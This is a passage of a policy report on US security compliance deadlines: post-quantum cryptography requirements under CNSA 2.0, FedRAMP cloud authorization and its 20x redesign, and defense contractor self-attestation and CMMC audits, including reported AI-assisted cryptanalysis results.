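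Several parts of the order are meant to remove obstacles. By 19 December 2026, NIST must revise its module validation process to make it faster, and procurement officials must propose a rule requiring covered contractors to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. Atsec considers the order one of the main reasons for Policy Letter 33, even though the order's 2030 and 2031 deadlines do not apply to the systems NIAP mainly serves.

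Ten days earlier, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), or NSPM-12, had changed the NSA's authority, replacing a 1990 directive and a 2022 memorandum. The commercial cryptographic standard for national security systems is now CNSSP 15, its successor, or interim guidance from the NSA's director. The director can therefore change the list of algorithms without waiting for the interagency Committee on National Security Systems to revise its policy. The director can also issue emergency directives to agency heads, including about systems that contractors run for them.

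In other respects, NSPM-12 gives the NSA less independence. The committee, chaired by a member of the National Security Council staff, now issues the lasting directives. It had 90 days to decide which of the NSA's standing orders to adopt, after which the NSA was to rescind the originals as appropriate. The White House budget office, with the NSA's support, oversees compliance by civilian agencies that own such systems. The NSA can act alone in an emergency or on cryptography, but it needs the committee for other standing requirements.

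### Adoption with and without a mandate

No US mandate required web browsers to adopt post-quantum cryptography, but Google turned on post-quantum key agreement by default in desktop Chrome in April 2024. By October 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for millions of sites, reported that post-quantum cryptography protected more than half of the human traffic on its network. Google has since set a 2029 deadline for its wider migration, a year before the first federal deadline.

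Government buyers, however, have few certified implementations to choose from. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) counts only 16 post-quantum implementations with FIPS 140-3 certification in September 2026. Traffic and certificates are different measures, but a national security system generally cannot use an implementation without the certificate, so the wait for validation also slows compliance with the mandate.

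The mandate could still matter, because key agreement was the easiest part to change. Google controls both a browser and many of the servers it connects to, so it could update both ends in software, and other connections fell back to the old method. Changing signatures requires cooperation from the companies that issue certificates, and the new signatures are much larger. An ML-DSA-87 signature is about 4,600 bytes, compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve signature in CNSA 1.0. Changing how devices check their firmware may require new hardware, and customers cannot easily see which method a device uses, so vendors have little commercial reason to spend money on it. If CNSA 2.0 changes practice beyond what vendors would have done anyway, it will most likely be in firmware and in long-lived government equipment.

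Much of the voluntary adoption also does not count as compliance. Browsers usually combine an elliptic curve with ML-KEM-768, a smaller version than the ML-KEM-1024 that the NSA requires. An agency could therefore protect most of its web traffic very well against being recorded now and decrypted later, and still not comply. It could also comply without gaining that protection, if it buys compliant equipment and leaves the new algorithms off.

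### What happens to a fixed list when attacks improve

The NSA's list depends on its algorithms staying strong for decades. In 2026 AI models began to test such assumptions faster than human reviewers had. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a signature method that had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. The company's model needed about 60 hours and $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

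The same model made the best attack on a weakened form of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, 200 to 800 times faster. That attack is still far from practical. Neither result affected CNSA 2.0, which does not include HAWK and requires a stronger version of AES. If the NSA had already put HAWK on its list, vendors would have been required to install it.

The model took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to verify it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone can run the code against the smaller version and see whether it recovers the key. An agency deciding whether to withdraw an algorithm may have to act on a proof that few people have checked.

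On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results that did concern the list, including a quantum algorithm for problems on the kind of structured lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The difficulty of earlier attacks grew exponentially with the size of each lattice component, but the difficulty of the new one grows much more slowly. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, found no practical danger. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Both standards also gain strength by adding components rather than enlarging them, so the speedup does not carry over directly. But the group expects the attack to improve, and Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long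 run.

The panel recommends continuing the transition, because a quantum computer could break today's methods with far fewer resources. It also advises users to choose the highest security level they can, which CNSA 2.0 already requires. Its advice conflicts with the NSA's on two other points.

One is hybrids, which combine two algorithms so that an attacker must break both. CIRG encourages them. The NSA does not require them for security and restricts their use, because they add complexity and more products fail through faulty implementation than through broken mathematics. Hybrids would also require a second migration when users drop the older algorithm. The NSA's objection is reasonable for the most common hybrid, ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. That combination would guard against an attack on lattices by ordinary computers, but a quantum computer able to run Anthropic's attack could also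 break the elliptic curve. Protecting against quantum attacks would require pairing ML-KEM with a second post-quantum method based on different mathematics.

The other disagreement is over whether to add algorithms with different designs. CIRG wants NIST to standardize more of them, even if they are less efficient, while the NSA said in 2024 that it had no plans to add future NIST standards to CNSA 2.0. Firmware is in the best position because its signature algorithms, LMS and XMSS, do not depend on lattices. ML-KEM does, and it is the list's only option for agreeing on keys. A short list helps interoperability while its algorithms remain secure, but if structured lattices were broken, every compliant system would need a replacement at once. The evidence now favors adding at least one backup algorithm.

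NSPM-12 would let the NSA announce that backup quickly, but vendors would still have to build it, laboratories would have to test it, and agencies would have to install it. The FAQ partly addresses this by calling for new equipment to have enough spare memory and processing power for future algorithms, a requirement that may prove as valuable as the choice of algorithms.

Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI describing weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding the details, but the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The findings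 therefore strengthen the case for replacing the old algorithms, despite long-term doubts about lattices.

### The evidence before 1 January 2027

The certificates counted so far show that few approved products are available, and outsiders can't easily see how practice is changing inside national security systems. The NSA must send the president a report on these systems' migration by 19 December 2026 and annually after that, but the order does not require it to publish the reports. Prevented attacks will be even harder to observe.

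The NSA's advice gives some indication of readiness. On 2 December 2026, 30 days before the purchase date, the agency urged owners and vendors to accelerate "immediately", and the first of its six steps was to inventory the cryptography they use. R Street Institute points out that agencies already had orders to do this, and that later steps must happen in sequence: an agency cannot issue new certificates before it has set up the authority that signs them. It warns that reading "immediately" as an order to finish rather than begin would cause outages.

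One early comparison gives some reason to doubt that the mandate is the main cause of speed. After finding the new weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner, though no rule required it. Both companies have money, skilled staff and direct knowledge of the flaws, which a small equipment supplier lacks. For that supplier, the date on which NIAP stops accepting its product may be the only warning it would lose money by ignoring.

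## FedRAMP: approving cloud services for federal agencies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers a whole cloud service, including how its staff run it, while FIPS 140 and CNSA 2.0 govern the cryptography inside a product. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) created FedRAMP in December 2011, as agencies began moving their data from government-owned servers to companies' data centers. Until then, each agency vetted services itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. FedRAMP was supposed to let them share one review. RAND researchers have since proposed a similar authorization for AI developers, and a US export rule, now withdrawn, used FedRAMP's controls.

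### How a service gets approved

The provider first works out how much harm a failure would do. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, describes three impact levels:

- Low: a leak, corruption or loss of the data would do limited harm.
- Moderate: the harm would be serious, such as a significant financial loss. About 76 percent of authorizations in April 2023 were at this level.
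- High: the harm could be severe or catastrophic. Police, emergency and health systems often fall here.

Each level has a baseline, a minimum set of security controls that draws on a NIST catalog. The moderate and high baselines include FIPS-validated encryption and a second login step besides the password. Under the traditional process, the service then goes through these steps:

1. The provider writes a security plan that explains how it implements each control and which controls it leaves to the customer.
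2. The provider hires an outside assessor, who tests the controls and reports the weaknesses.
3. The provider lists the weaknesses with dates for fixing them.
4. A federal agency that wants the service acts as its sponsor. It reviews the documents and issues an authorization, in which a named official accepts the remaining risk.
5. FedRAMP's office, part of the General Services Administration (GSA), reviews the documents and lists the service on a public marketplace.
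6. The provider keeps sending security reports to its customers, which is known as continuous monitoring. FedTech's *FISMA Report Identifies Gaps in Federal Cloud Security* (2015) describes monthly scans and a 30-day limit for fixing serious vulnerabilities.

Providers could also apply to a joint board of three agencies' chief information officers. Agency officials told GAO that the board took longer but seemed to review services in more detail. A 2022 law created a new board to replace it.

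Other agencies can reuse the documents, but each must issue its own authorization. In April 2023, the 24 largest agencies held 1,478 authorizations, while the marketplace listed 300 authorized services. Each agency also does some of the security work itself. For example, a provider can encrypt stored files, but the agency has to close the accounts of employees who leave.

### What approval costs

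GAO asked six agencies and 13 providers what they had spent on authorizations between 2020 and 2022. Agencies' estimates ranged from $12,000 to $706,000 per service. Eight providers gave estimates ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totaling about $12.4 million.

These figures are rough because few of the organizations had tracked their actual costs, and the organizations counted different things. One provider's $367,000 covered only the assessor, while a small business's $3 million included staff, contractors and infrastructure changes. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave one average, about $380,000, for all 27 services it had sponsored. GAO concluded that OMB could not use such data to tell whether it was meeting its goal of reducing costs. The data also don't separate the cost of proving that a service is secure from the cost of making it harder to attack.

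Evidence on how long approval takes is mostly anecdotal. One official told GAO that a provider took so long that the agency issued its own authorization in the meantime. Microsoft's GCC High service spent nearly five years in review, which was unusual.

### The deadline of June 2014

OMB gave agencies until 5 June 2014 to bring their existing cloud services into line with FedRAMP. Inspectors general, who are agencies' internal watchdogs, then examined 77 commercial cloud contracts at 19 civilian agencies. Federal News Network (2015), which quotes their report, says 59 systems missed the deadline. An addendum to the *Cloud Computing Initiative Report* by CIGIE, the inspectors general's council, raised the count to 60, or 78 percent, because one agency had wrongly classed a system as compliant. This rate applies only to the sample, since the inspectors general chose the contracts themselves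 and the council estimated that agencies had 348 in all.

The inspectors general found that agencies had not planned for the deadline and that some contractors did not think the rule applied to them. FedRAMP's office could not force an agency to comply, and there was "no discernible penalty" for missing the date. Nextgov's *Is FedRAMP Toothless?* (2014) reported that the agencies seemed likely to face little reprimand. According to Federal News Network, an OMB official responded that the report left out "significant progress" agencies had made.

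Many agencies did not know which systems the deadline covered. Nine of the 19 lacked an accurate inventory. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in *Audit Reports* that the department had correctly listed only five of its 11 cloud systems, recorded four as something else, and missed two. By early 2015 agencies had reported 81 compliant systems, but FedTech noted that it was unclear how many had to comply, so nobody could calculate a government-wide compliance rate.

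### More authorizations, but still some unauthorized services

Use of the program grew. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) reported that authorizations at the 24 largest agencies rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. But when GAO surveyed those agencies in mid-2018, four years after the deadline, 15 said they were also using services that FedRAMP had not authorized. One agency used 90 of them, and the other 14 used 157 in total.

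Some agencies said no authorized service met their needs. Others said providers did not want to pay for approval without enough federal customers. OMB did not collect data on services outside the program, so it could not enforce the rule.

GAO's 2024 audit found that authorizations had grown by a further 60 percent by April 2023. Nine agencies, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP, told OMB that they were using unauthorized services. The drop from 15 agencies to nine may not be a real improvement, because the first figure comes from GAO's survey and the second from agencies' reports to OMB. VA and the Treasury were not among the nine, but they told GAO that they had used unauthorized services, perhaps in a different period.

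The number of authorizations is also uncertain because it depends on letters that agencies send voluntarily to FedRAMP's office. When GAO checked ten systems for its 2019 audit, the office had received the right letter for only three. Actual use was therefore probably higher than the count, and some of the growth may reflect better record-keeping. If a letter is missing, the office may not know that the agency is a customer and may be slow to warn it about a security incident.

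Eleven agencies said FedRAMP had made their data safer, ten saw no change, one thought its data were less secure, and two did not answer. The agency that reported a decline said it had less control over its data, and less insight into it, after moving to the cloud. These answers are opinions, and they may partly reflect the move to the cloud rather than FedRAMP.

### What agencies check after approval

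GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined cloud services already in use. Auditors checked two cloud systems at each of four agencies for evidence of three practices: continuous monitoring, incident response plans, and a service agreement with measurable, enforceable performance targets. The table shows how many systems at each agency fully met GAO's criteria.

| Agency | Monitoring | Incident response | Service agreement |
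|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| State | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Veterans Affairs | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Small Business Administration | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

VA policy required the agency to collect audit logs, but VA gave GAO no evidence that it had collected or reviewed them for either system. The State Department could not show that it had read one provider's security reports. The Small Business Administration had written plans for managing vulnerabilities but could not produce a scan or similar proof that it used the tools.

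An agency that fails to produce evidence may still have done the work, and eight systems cannot represent the whole government. But the problem is old. CIGIE's *Best Practices for Federal Agencies to Strengthen Cloud Security* (March 2026) draws on 35 audit reports from 2014 to 2024, and its six recommendations include continuous monitoring and oversight of providers.

In the earlier audit, Transportation had misclassified or missed more than half of its cloud systems, but in 2026 it was the only one of the four agencies to meet every criterion. GAO did not investigate the reasons for this improvement, so the deadline may have contributed little to it.

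### Separate versions for government customers

Some companies sell the government its own version of a commercial product. Microsoft offers two, Government Community Cloud (GCC) and the more expensive GCC High. FedRAMP did make some providers change their systems. They told GAO that they had to update their infrastructure to meet federal requirements, and three included that work in their cost estimates. The estimates do not show whether the providers' other customers received the same protection.

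A company can also use a host that already has approval. *Vannevar Earns FedRAMP High Authorization for AI-Driven Tech* (Edwards, 2026) describes a software company that obtained its authorization through a partnership with Knox Systems. GovDataHosting's *FedRAMP 20x and new certification classes*, a sales page, promises customers that they will "inherit" the host's controls. Using such a host may improve security, because a specialist might run servers better than a small software company. But it gives the software company little reason to improve security in its own offices and development systems.

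The evidence is therefore strongest for changes in the systems that serve government, and weak for wider effects on the companies. Even the government versions are not always fully separate. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found that Microsoft used engineers based in China to help maintain government systems, including GCC High. The Justice Department barred non-US citizens from such work unless it granted a waiver. Microsoft did not mention foreign engineers in the security plan it gave the department, although it says it told officials about them before 2020. The company has since ended the practice.

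FedRAMP authorization also did not prevent a serious breach of GCC. In 2023 Chinese state-sponsored hackers broke into the service and stole data and emails from the commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and other senior officials. One breach cannot show whether authorized services are safer than others.

### The review of GCC High

ProPublica's investigation also gives the most detailed account of a weak review. It draws on internal FedRAMP documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

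- Early 2020: the Justice Department authorized GCC High after an assessor hired by Microsoft had evaluated it, and soon began using it.
- April 2020: the documents reached FedRAMP. Its reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where Microsoft encrypted it.
- October 2023: after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP still did not have adequate diagrams. It ended the review and told Microsoft that it would have to start again.
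- Summer 2024: a new director reopened the case. The new team got through only two of the product's many services and found problems with how Microsoft looked for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them.
- 26 December 2024: FedRAMP authorized GCC High, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks.

The reviewers explained in their summary that a refusal "would impact multiple agencies" already using the product. FedRAMP let agencies use a service during its review, so each year of delay made refusal more disruptive. Tony Sager, a former NSA computer scientist, called the result "security theater". Unlike the assessors in ordinary compliance theater, FedRAMP's reviewers were not satisfied; they knew what was missing but did not feel able to refuse.

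Microsoft says that it provided "comprehensive documentation", and its representative argued that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. Reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied that level of detail. The government could not check the encryption without the missing documents, though their absence does not prove that the encryption was faulty.

The outside assessors were a weak safeguard because providers choose and pay them. FedRAMP knew of this conflict of interest and encouraged assessors to pass on criticism privately. A former reviewer said two assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, admitted they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet.

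Assessors may also be deceived. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government itself.

Agencies can still commit to a product before its review is over. In July 2026, VA clarified that a company can win a cloud contract without already being certified (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). This lets newer companies compete, but an agency that has already chosen a supplier has a stake in the product being approved, as the Justice Department did with GCC High.

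### FedRAMP 20x

In March 2025 GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which it hoped would shorten authorizations by up to half. Providers used to write a paragraph about each control. Under 20x their systems measure security automatically and repeatedly, and FedRAMP compares the results with a list of "Key Security Indicators". A provider that once described its encryption policy might now report how many of its databases are encrypted.

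FedRAMP finalized the rules in June 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*). It now issues certifications in four classes, and agencies still make their own authorization decisions. The results below are as of 3 November 2026 and come from Will (2026), *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

| Class | Nearest older category | Full 20x certifications | Pilot certifications |
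|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready (a preliminary status) | 7 | – |
| B | Low | 0 | 12 |
| C | Moderate | 1 | About 14 |
| D | High | 0 | – |

The first full Class C certification went to Perplexity, an AI search company. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a pilot certification in the same class, and nearly 100 products are in process, including at least one from Anthropic. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely but admits it lacks the data to show this.

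Most of the increase in approvals came from FedRAMP's older process. FedRAMP reports 144 authorizations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, nearly half the number on its entire marketplace list in April 2023, and says it eliminated its backlog. By the end of that fiscal year, only the first 12 pilots had come through the new process, 20x.

The program did this with fewer people. ProPublica reports that about two dozen employees remain after staff cuts and that the $10 million budget is the lowest in a decade. Former FedRAMP workers told its reporters that the program had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that reforms had strengthened oversight and that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. A 2024 White House memo had called for a program able to test providers' claims itself.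 Under GSA's narrower view, the program depends on agencies to study the evidence, but GAO's 2026 audit found that some could not show they had read the reports they already received.

However, the old process is a poor standard for comparison. Years of correspondence with Microsoft did not produce the diagrams, and a written security plan can be out of date soon after the assessor leaves. Automated measurements can reveal a lapse within days, but they still come from the provider and cover only what the indicators measure. A count of encrypted databases would not have shown FedRAMP's reviewers how data moved through GCC High.

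The entry requirements are lighter too. To apply for Class A, a company can submit a SOC 2 Type II report, a common commercial audit of whether its controls worked over a period of months. Once the service has a federal customer, the company has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class (FedRAMP, 2026). In a separate notice, FedRAMP says providers should not have to spend heavily on processes used only for government. This could reduce the need for separate government versions, so that improvements reach all customers, but it could also mean that agencies accept ordinary commercial security.

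FedRAMP has made some of its evidence easier for outsiders to check. Its marketplace now distinguishes pilot certifications from full ones. FedRAMP reports that since November 2026, product pages have also shown which outside services a product relies on and whether those services are certified.

Secureframe, which sells compliance software, reports in its *FedRAMP 20x Roadmap* (2026) that the new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027 for every provider, including those approved under the old process. Providers that still do not follow them after 1 February 2028 will lose their certification. In 2014 FedRAMP had no power over the agencies that missed its deadline, but it can remove a provider's certification itself. The GCC High case suggests that this will be hardest when many agencies depend on the product.

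## Defense contractors: from self-declared compliance in 2017 to outside audits in 2026

Defense contractors and their suppliers had to meet a security standard by 31 December 2017. For years, the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) mostly took their word that they had done so, whereas cloud providers seeking FedRAMP approval have to hire an outside assessor. Under a newer program, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Department planned to require outside audits for many new contracts from 10 November 2026, but it suspended that step in July 2026. By then, Congress had already decided in the 2026 defense act to extend the model to AI.

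### The clause and the 110 requirements

The duty comes from a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. It applies to contractors that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive material such as drawings of an aircraft part. They must report cyber incidents to the Department within 72 hours, pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle the information, and follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements.

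Most of these requirements are ordinary precautions. The contractor must limit what each employee can open, require more than a password at login, keep logs, and fix known flaws. It must also encrypt CUI with FIPS-validated modules, which are in short supply. Small firms are not exempt. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that even a small supplier may hold critical data or connect to a larger company's network.

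Contractors could meet the deadline by planning to add protections they still lacked. Two of the 110 requirements call for documents: a security plan describing how the firm protects its systems, and plans of action for correcting whatever is missing. In September 2017 the Department's procurement office told contractors they could use these documents to show that they had implemented the standard by the end of the year. A firm without a second login step could therefore write that it would add one in 2019 and still count itself compliant in 2017.

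In practice, defense contractors could meet the 31 December 2017 deadline by writing a plan for what they would fix later. They kept these plans themselves, and no official had to approve them. Under FedRAMP, a federal official has to accept the risk from anything a provider plans to fix later.

### What auditors found after the deadline

The Secretary of Defense asked the Department's inspector general to check how contractors protected controlled unclassified information (CUI). The inspector general published *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) about 18 months after the deadline. The auditors selected 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million but could evaluate the contracts of only nine, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a summary by NDIA, a defense industry association.

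The contractors did not consistently follow the standard. Crowell & Moring's *Uncontrolled Information* (2019), a law firm's note, lists common failures:

- multifactor authentication, the second login step
- strong passwords
- finding and fixing known vulnerabilities
- control of removable media, such as USB drives

Inside Defense's *Audit finds DOD agencies failed to check adequacy of contractor cybersecurity* adds that the military services and defense agencies had no process for verifying whether contractors met the requirements. In May 2025, the DoD Office of Inspector General still listed two of the audit's recommendations as open.

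GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) puts the industry at 200,000 companies, so nine contractors are too few to show how common the failures were. But a later review had similar results. CSIS reports that in 2022 the inspector general examined ten research contractors and found all of them in violation of the standard, more than four years after the deadline for meeting it.

The evidence on attacks is weaker. Contractors reported 248 cyber incidents to the Department between March 2015 and June 2018, and NDIA says these reports prompted the 2019 audit. The count cannot show whether the deadline helped, because the period ended only six months after it and firms could not report intrusions they had not noticed.

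### Why firms misjudge their own security

From late 2020, contractors that wanted new work had to post a score in a government database. A firm starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it does not meet, and the lowest possible score is −203. Officials could now see the score, but in most cases the contractor still calculated it.

Some firms scored themselves inaccurately without meaning to. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits CMMC's assessors, has to meet the same standard and admits that its own self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor". A practice audit and then a government audit were more thorough. The Cyber AB blames a conflict of interest, since the staff who report gaps to management are usually the ones who were supposed to prevent them. The Cyber AB exists because of outside audits, so it has reason to criticize self-assessment,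 but it is unlikely to have invented its own failure.

Self-reported scores can be far too high. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, posted a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the true figure at −142. The company did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. This is an extreme case, and it ended in a legal settlement. The Cyber AB says the Department found that contractors in general were misreporting their scores, but gives no figures.

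### Punishing false attestations

The main legal threat behind a self-reported score is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. The Justice Department has announced settlements including these:

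| Organization | Year | Payment | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | It misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules in federal contracts |
| Pennsylvania State University | 2024 | $1.25 million | It lacked required controls and gave false dates for adding them |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | It posted a false score and was slow to correct it |
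| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 | It posted a score of 98 that did not describe a real system holding defense data |

The Penn State case is the most relevant to the 2017 loophole, which let a contractor treat a plan as compliance. The contractor still risked liability if the plan gave dates it did not intend to meet.

The law covers reckless statements as well as deliberate lies, but not honest mistakes. It depends heavily on insiders, because outsiders can rarely tell that a score is false. With only a handful of settlements in an industry of 200,000 companies, getting caught looks unlikely. The Cyber AB argues that self-assessment failed despite this legal threat, and the inspector general's findings support that view. Mitch and colleagues list verification and enforcement among the elements a security regime needs. The 2017 rule had some enforcement but almost no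 routine verification, so the government seldom knew which companies to punish.

### CMMC and its phases

The Department announced CMMC in 2019 to check compliance with the existing standard. After complaints about cost and complexity, it cut the program from five levels to three and allowed more self-assessment. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) dates the final rule to October 2024, almost seven years after the original deadline.

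| Level | Contractors covered | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those with only basic contract information | Basic precautions | The contractor |
| 2 | Those with CUI | The 110 requirements | The contractor or an outside firm, depending on the contract |
| 3 | Those on high-priority programs that face sophisticated attackers | The 110 and some stricter ones | Government staff |

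An outside assessor reads the firm's policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests some of the controls. The certificate normally lasts three years. The rule also narrows the old loophole. A contractor can get a conditional certificate with at least 88 points, but it must close the remaining gaps within 180 days and cannot postpone most of the important requirements.

The Department planned to introduce the program in four phases:

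1. From 10 November 2025, new contracts could require a self-assessment at Level 1 or 2. Officials could ask for an outside audit if they chose.
2. From 10 November 2026, new contracts at the more sensitive end of Level 2 would require an outside audit.
3. From November 2027, Level 3 reviews would begin.
4. From November 2028, the rules would apply to all covered contracts, including extensions of old ones.

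Some buyers moved faster than the schedule. CSIS reports that program offices wrote outside audit requirements into solicitations in 2026, and that large contractors demanded Level 2 from suppliers. Ivezic, in *CNSA 2.0 for the Defense Industrial Base*, says suppliers that could not show they were ready were losing places on bids before the audits became mandatory. Ivezic runs a firm that sells compliance advice, but the two accounts agree.

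### Too few assessors for the 2026 date

On 13 July 2026 the Department suspended the second phase before it began, along with the two later phases. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs". The other reason was a shortage of assessors. SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* (2026) quotes the suspension memo on "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity". According to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), chief information officer Kirsten Davies said there were too few assessors to do the work by November.

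GAO had warned in March that the Department had no plan for such a shortage. According to CSIS, GAO also cautioned that relying on waivers to deal with one would undermine the program's purpose.

Assessment capacity grew from 92 firms and 633 certified assessors in late 2025, by CSIS's count, to more than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors by August 2026, according to the Cyber AB. About 2,000 contractors had obtained Level 2 certificates since early 2025. The Department's 2024 rule estimated that roughly 77,000 companies would eventually need one, so fewer than 3 percent of them had been certified.

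If 77,000 companies must renew every three years, assessors have to complete about 25,700 audits a year. They have averaged about 1,300 a year since early 2025, roughly a twentieth of that number. The rule requires at least three certified assessors for each audit. If each assessor worked on one audit at a time, 1,100 assessors would make about 370 teams, and each team would have to finish an audit about every five days, including weekends and holidays.

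However, contractors did not all need certificates on the first day, because the requirement applied only to new contracts at first and spread to the rest by 2028. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of that year. SBA (2026), a Small Business Administration news release, makes the shortage look worse by comparing "about 100 approved assessors" with more than 120,000 small businesses. The 100 are assessment firms rather than individual assessors, and many of the businesses could have assessed themselves.

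Waiting times nevertheless suggest that the shortage was real. In early 2026, ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that the contractor IntelliGenesis could not book an assessor before March, and that postponing would push the audit to October. The Cyber AB blames part of the delay on background checks, which take several months for each new assessor. It proposes using commercial checks instead and requiring two assessors per audit rather than three.

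Faster growth might also have lowered the quality of the audits. A 2025 inspector general audit found that the Department had authorized assessment firms without first properly ensuring that they met every eligibility requirement, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026). One recommendation in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) was to check employment records to confirm that a firm's certified assessors worked there.

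### What readiness surveys are worth

Ivezic repeats an estimate that only about 1 percent of the defense supply chain was fully prepared for the audits, but does not say who made it or define "prepared." Dividing the 2,000 certified firms by Ivezic's count of 220,000 contractors gives almost the same figure, but most of those contractors would never have needed an outside audit.

Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which sell security products and services to contractors, published surveys in August 2026. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that both found contractors more confident of their compliance but less able to prove it. That fits what auditors found in 2019 and 2022, but it also gives contractors a reason to buy help from the companies that published the surveys.

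### The cost to small firms

The SBA Office of Advocacy says in *Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2026) that the Department underestimated the cost of compliance. SBA estimates that a small firm could spend up to $593,800 to comply if it needs an outside audit, and $388,600 if it can assess itself. The Department estimates about $102,000 for an outside audit at Level 2, including $31,000 for the assessment firm.

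Most of the difference arises because SBA counted the cost of meeting the 110 requirements and the Department did not. The Department left it out because contractors with CUI have had to meet those requirements since 2017. A firm that had complied in 2017 would mainly pay for the audit, while one that had only written a plan would also have to pay for new systems. CSIS notes that some critics of CMMC confuse the cost of the audit with the cost of meeting the requirements.

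If SBA's two figures are comparable, contractors still bear about two thirds of the cost after the suspension because they must meet the requirements and assess themselves. The suspension saves a compliant contractor roughly $205,000, so a contractor that saves much more has probably decided not to comply.

The requirements still burden small firms. Extra expenses include practice audits, which ExecutiveGov prices at $40,000. A newcomer may have to pay all its compliance costs before it wins its first defense contract, while established suppliers have already spread theirs over earlier contracts. Large contractors also demand Level 2 from suppliers that hold no CUI, in case those suppliers receive some later. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, adds that the Department marks CUI inconsistently, which leaves firms unsure what they have to protect.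 Clearer marking would cut costs without weakening any control.

The Cyber AB answers that about 80 percent of assessment firms are small businesses and have passed an audit against the same standard. These firms are a poor comparison for a machine shop because their business is cybersecurity.

### After the suspension

Contractors must still follow the clause, and the Department says it will enforce the standard through self-assessments and selected government audits. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that officials must remove the outside audits from solicitations and existing contracts. Most contractors are therefore back to declaring their own compliance, though they now have a posted score and face more legal risk than in 2017.

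Some contractors are going ahead with the audits anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a Redspin survey in which most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, so its respondents may be keener on certification than most contractors. The 2,000 certificates are firmer evidence that the approaching date, and the customers who acted on it early, changed some firms' behavior. They show that those firms passed an audit, but not how many improved their security to do so.

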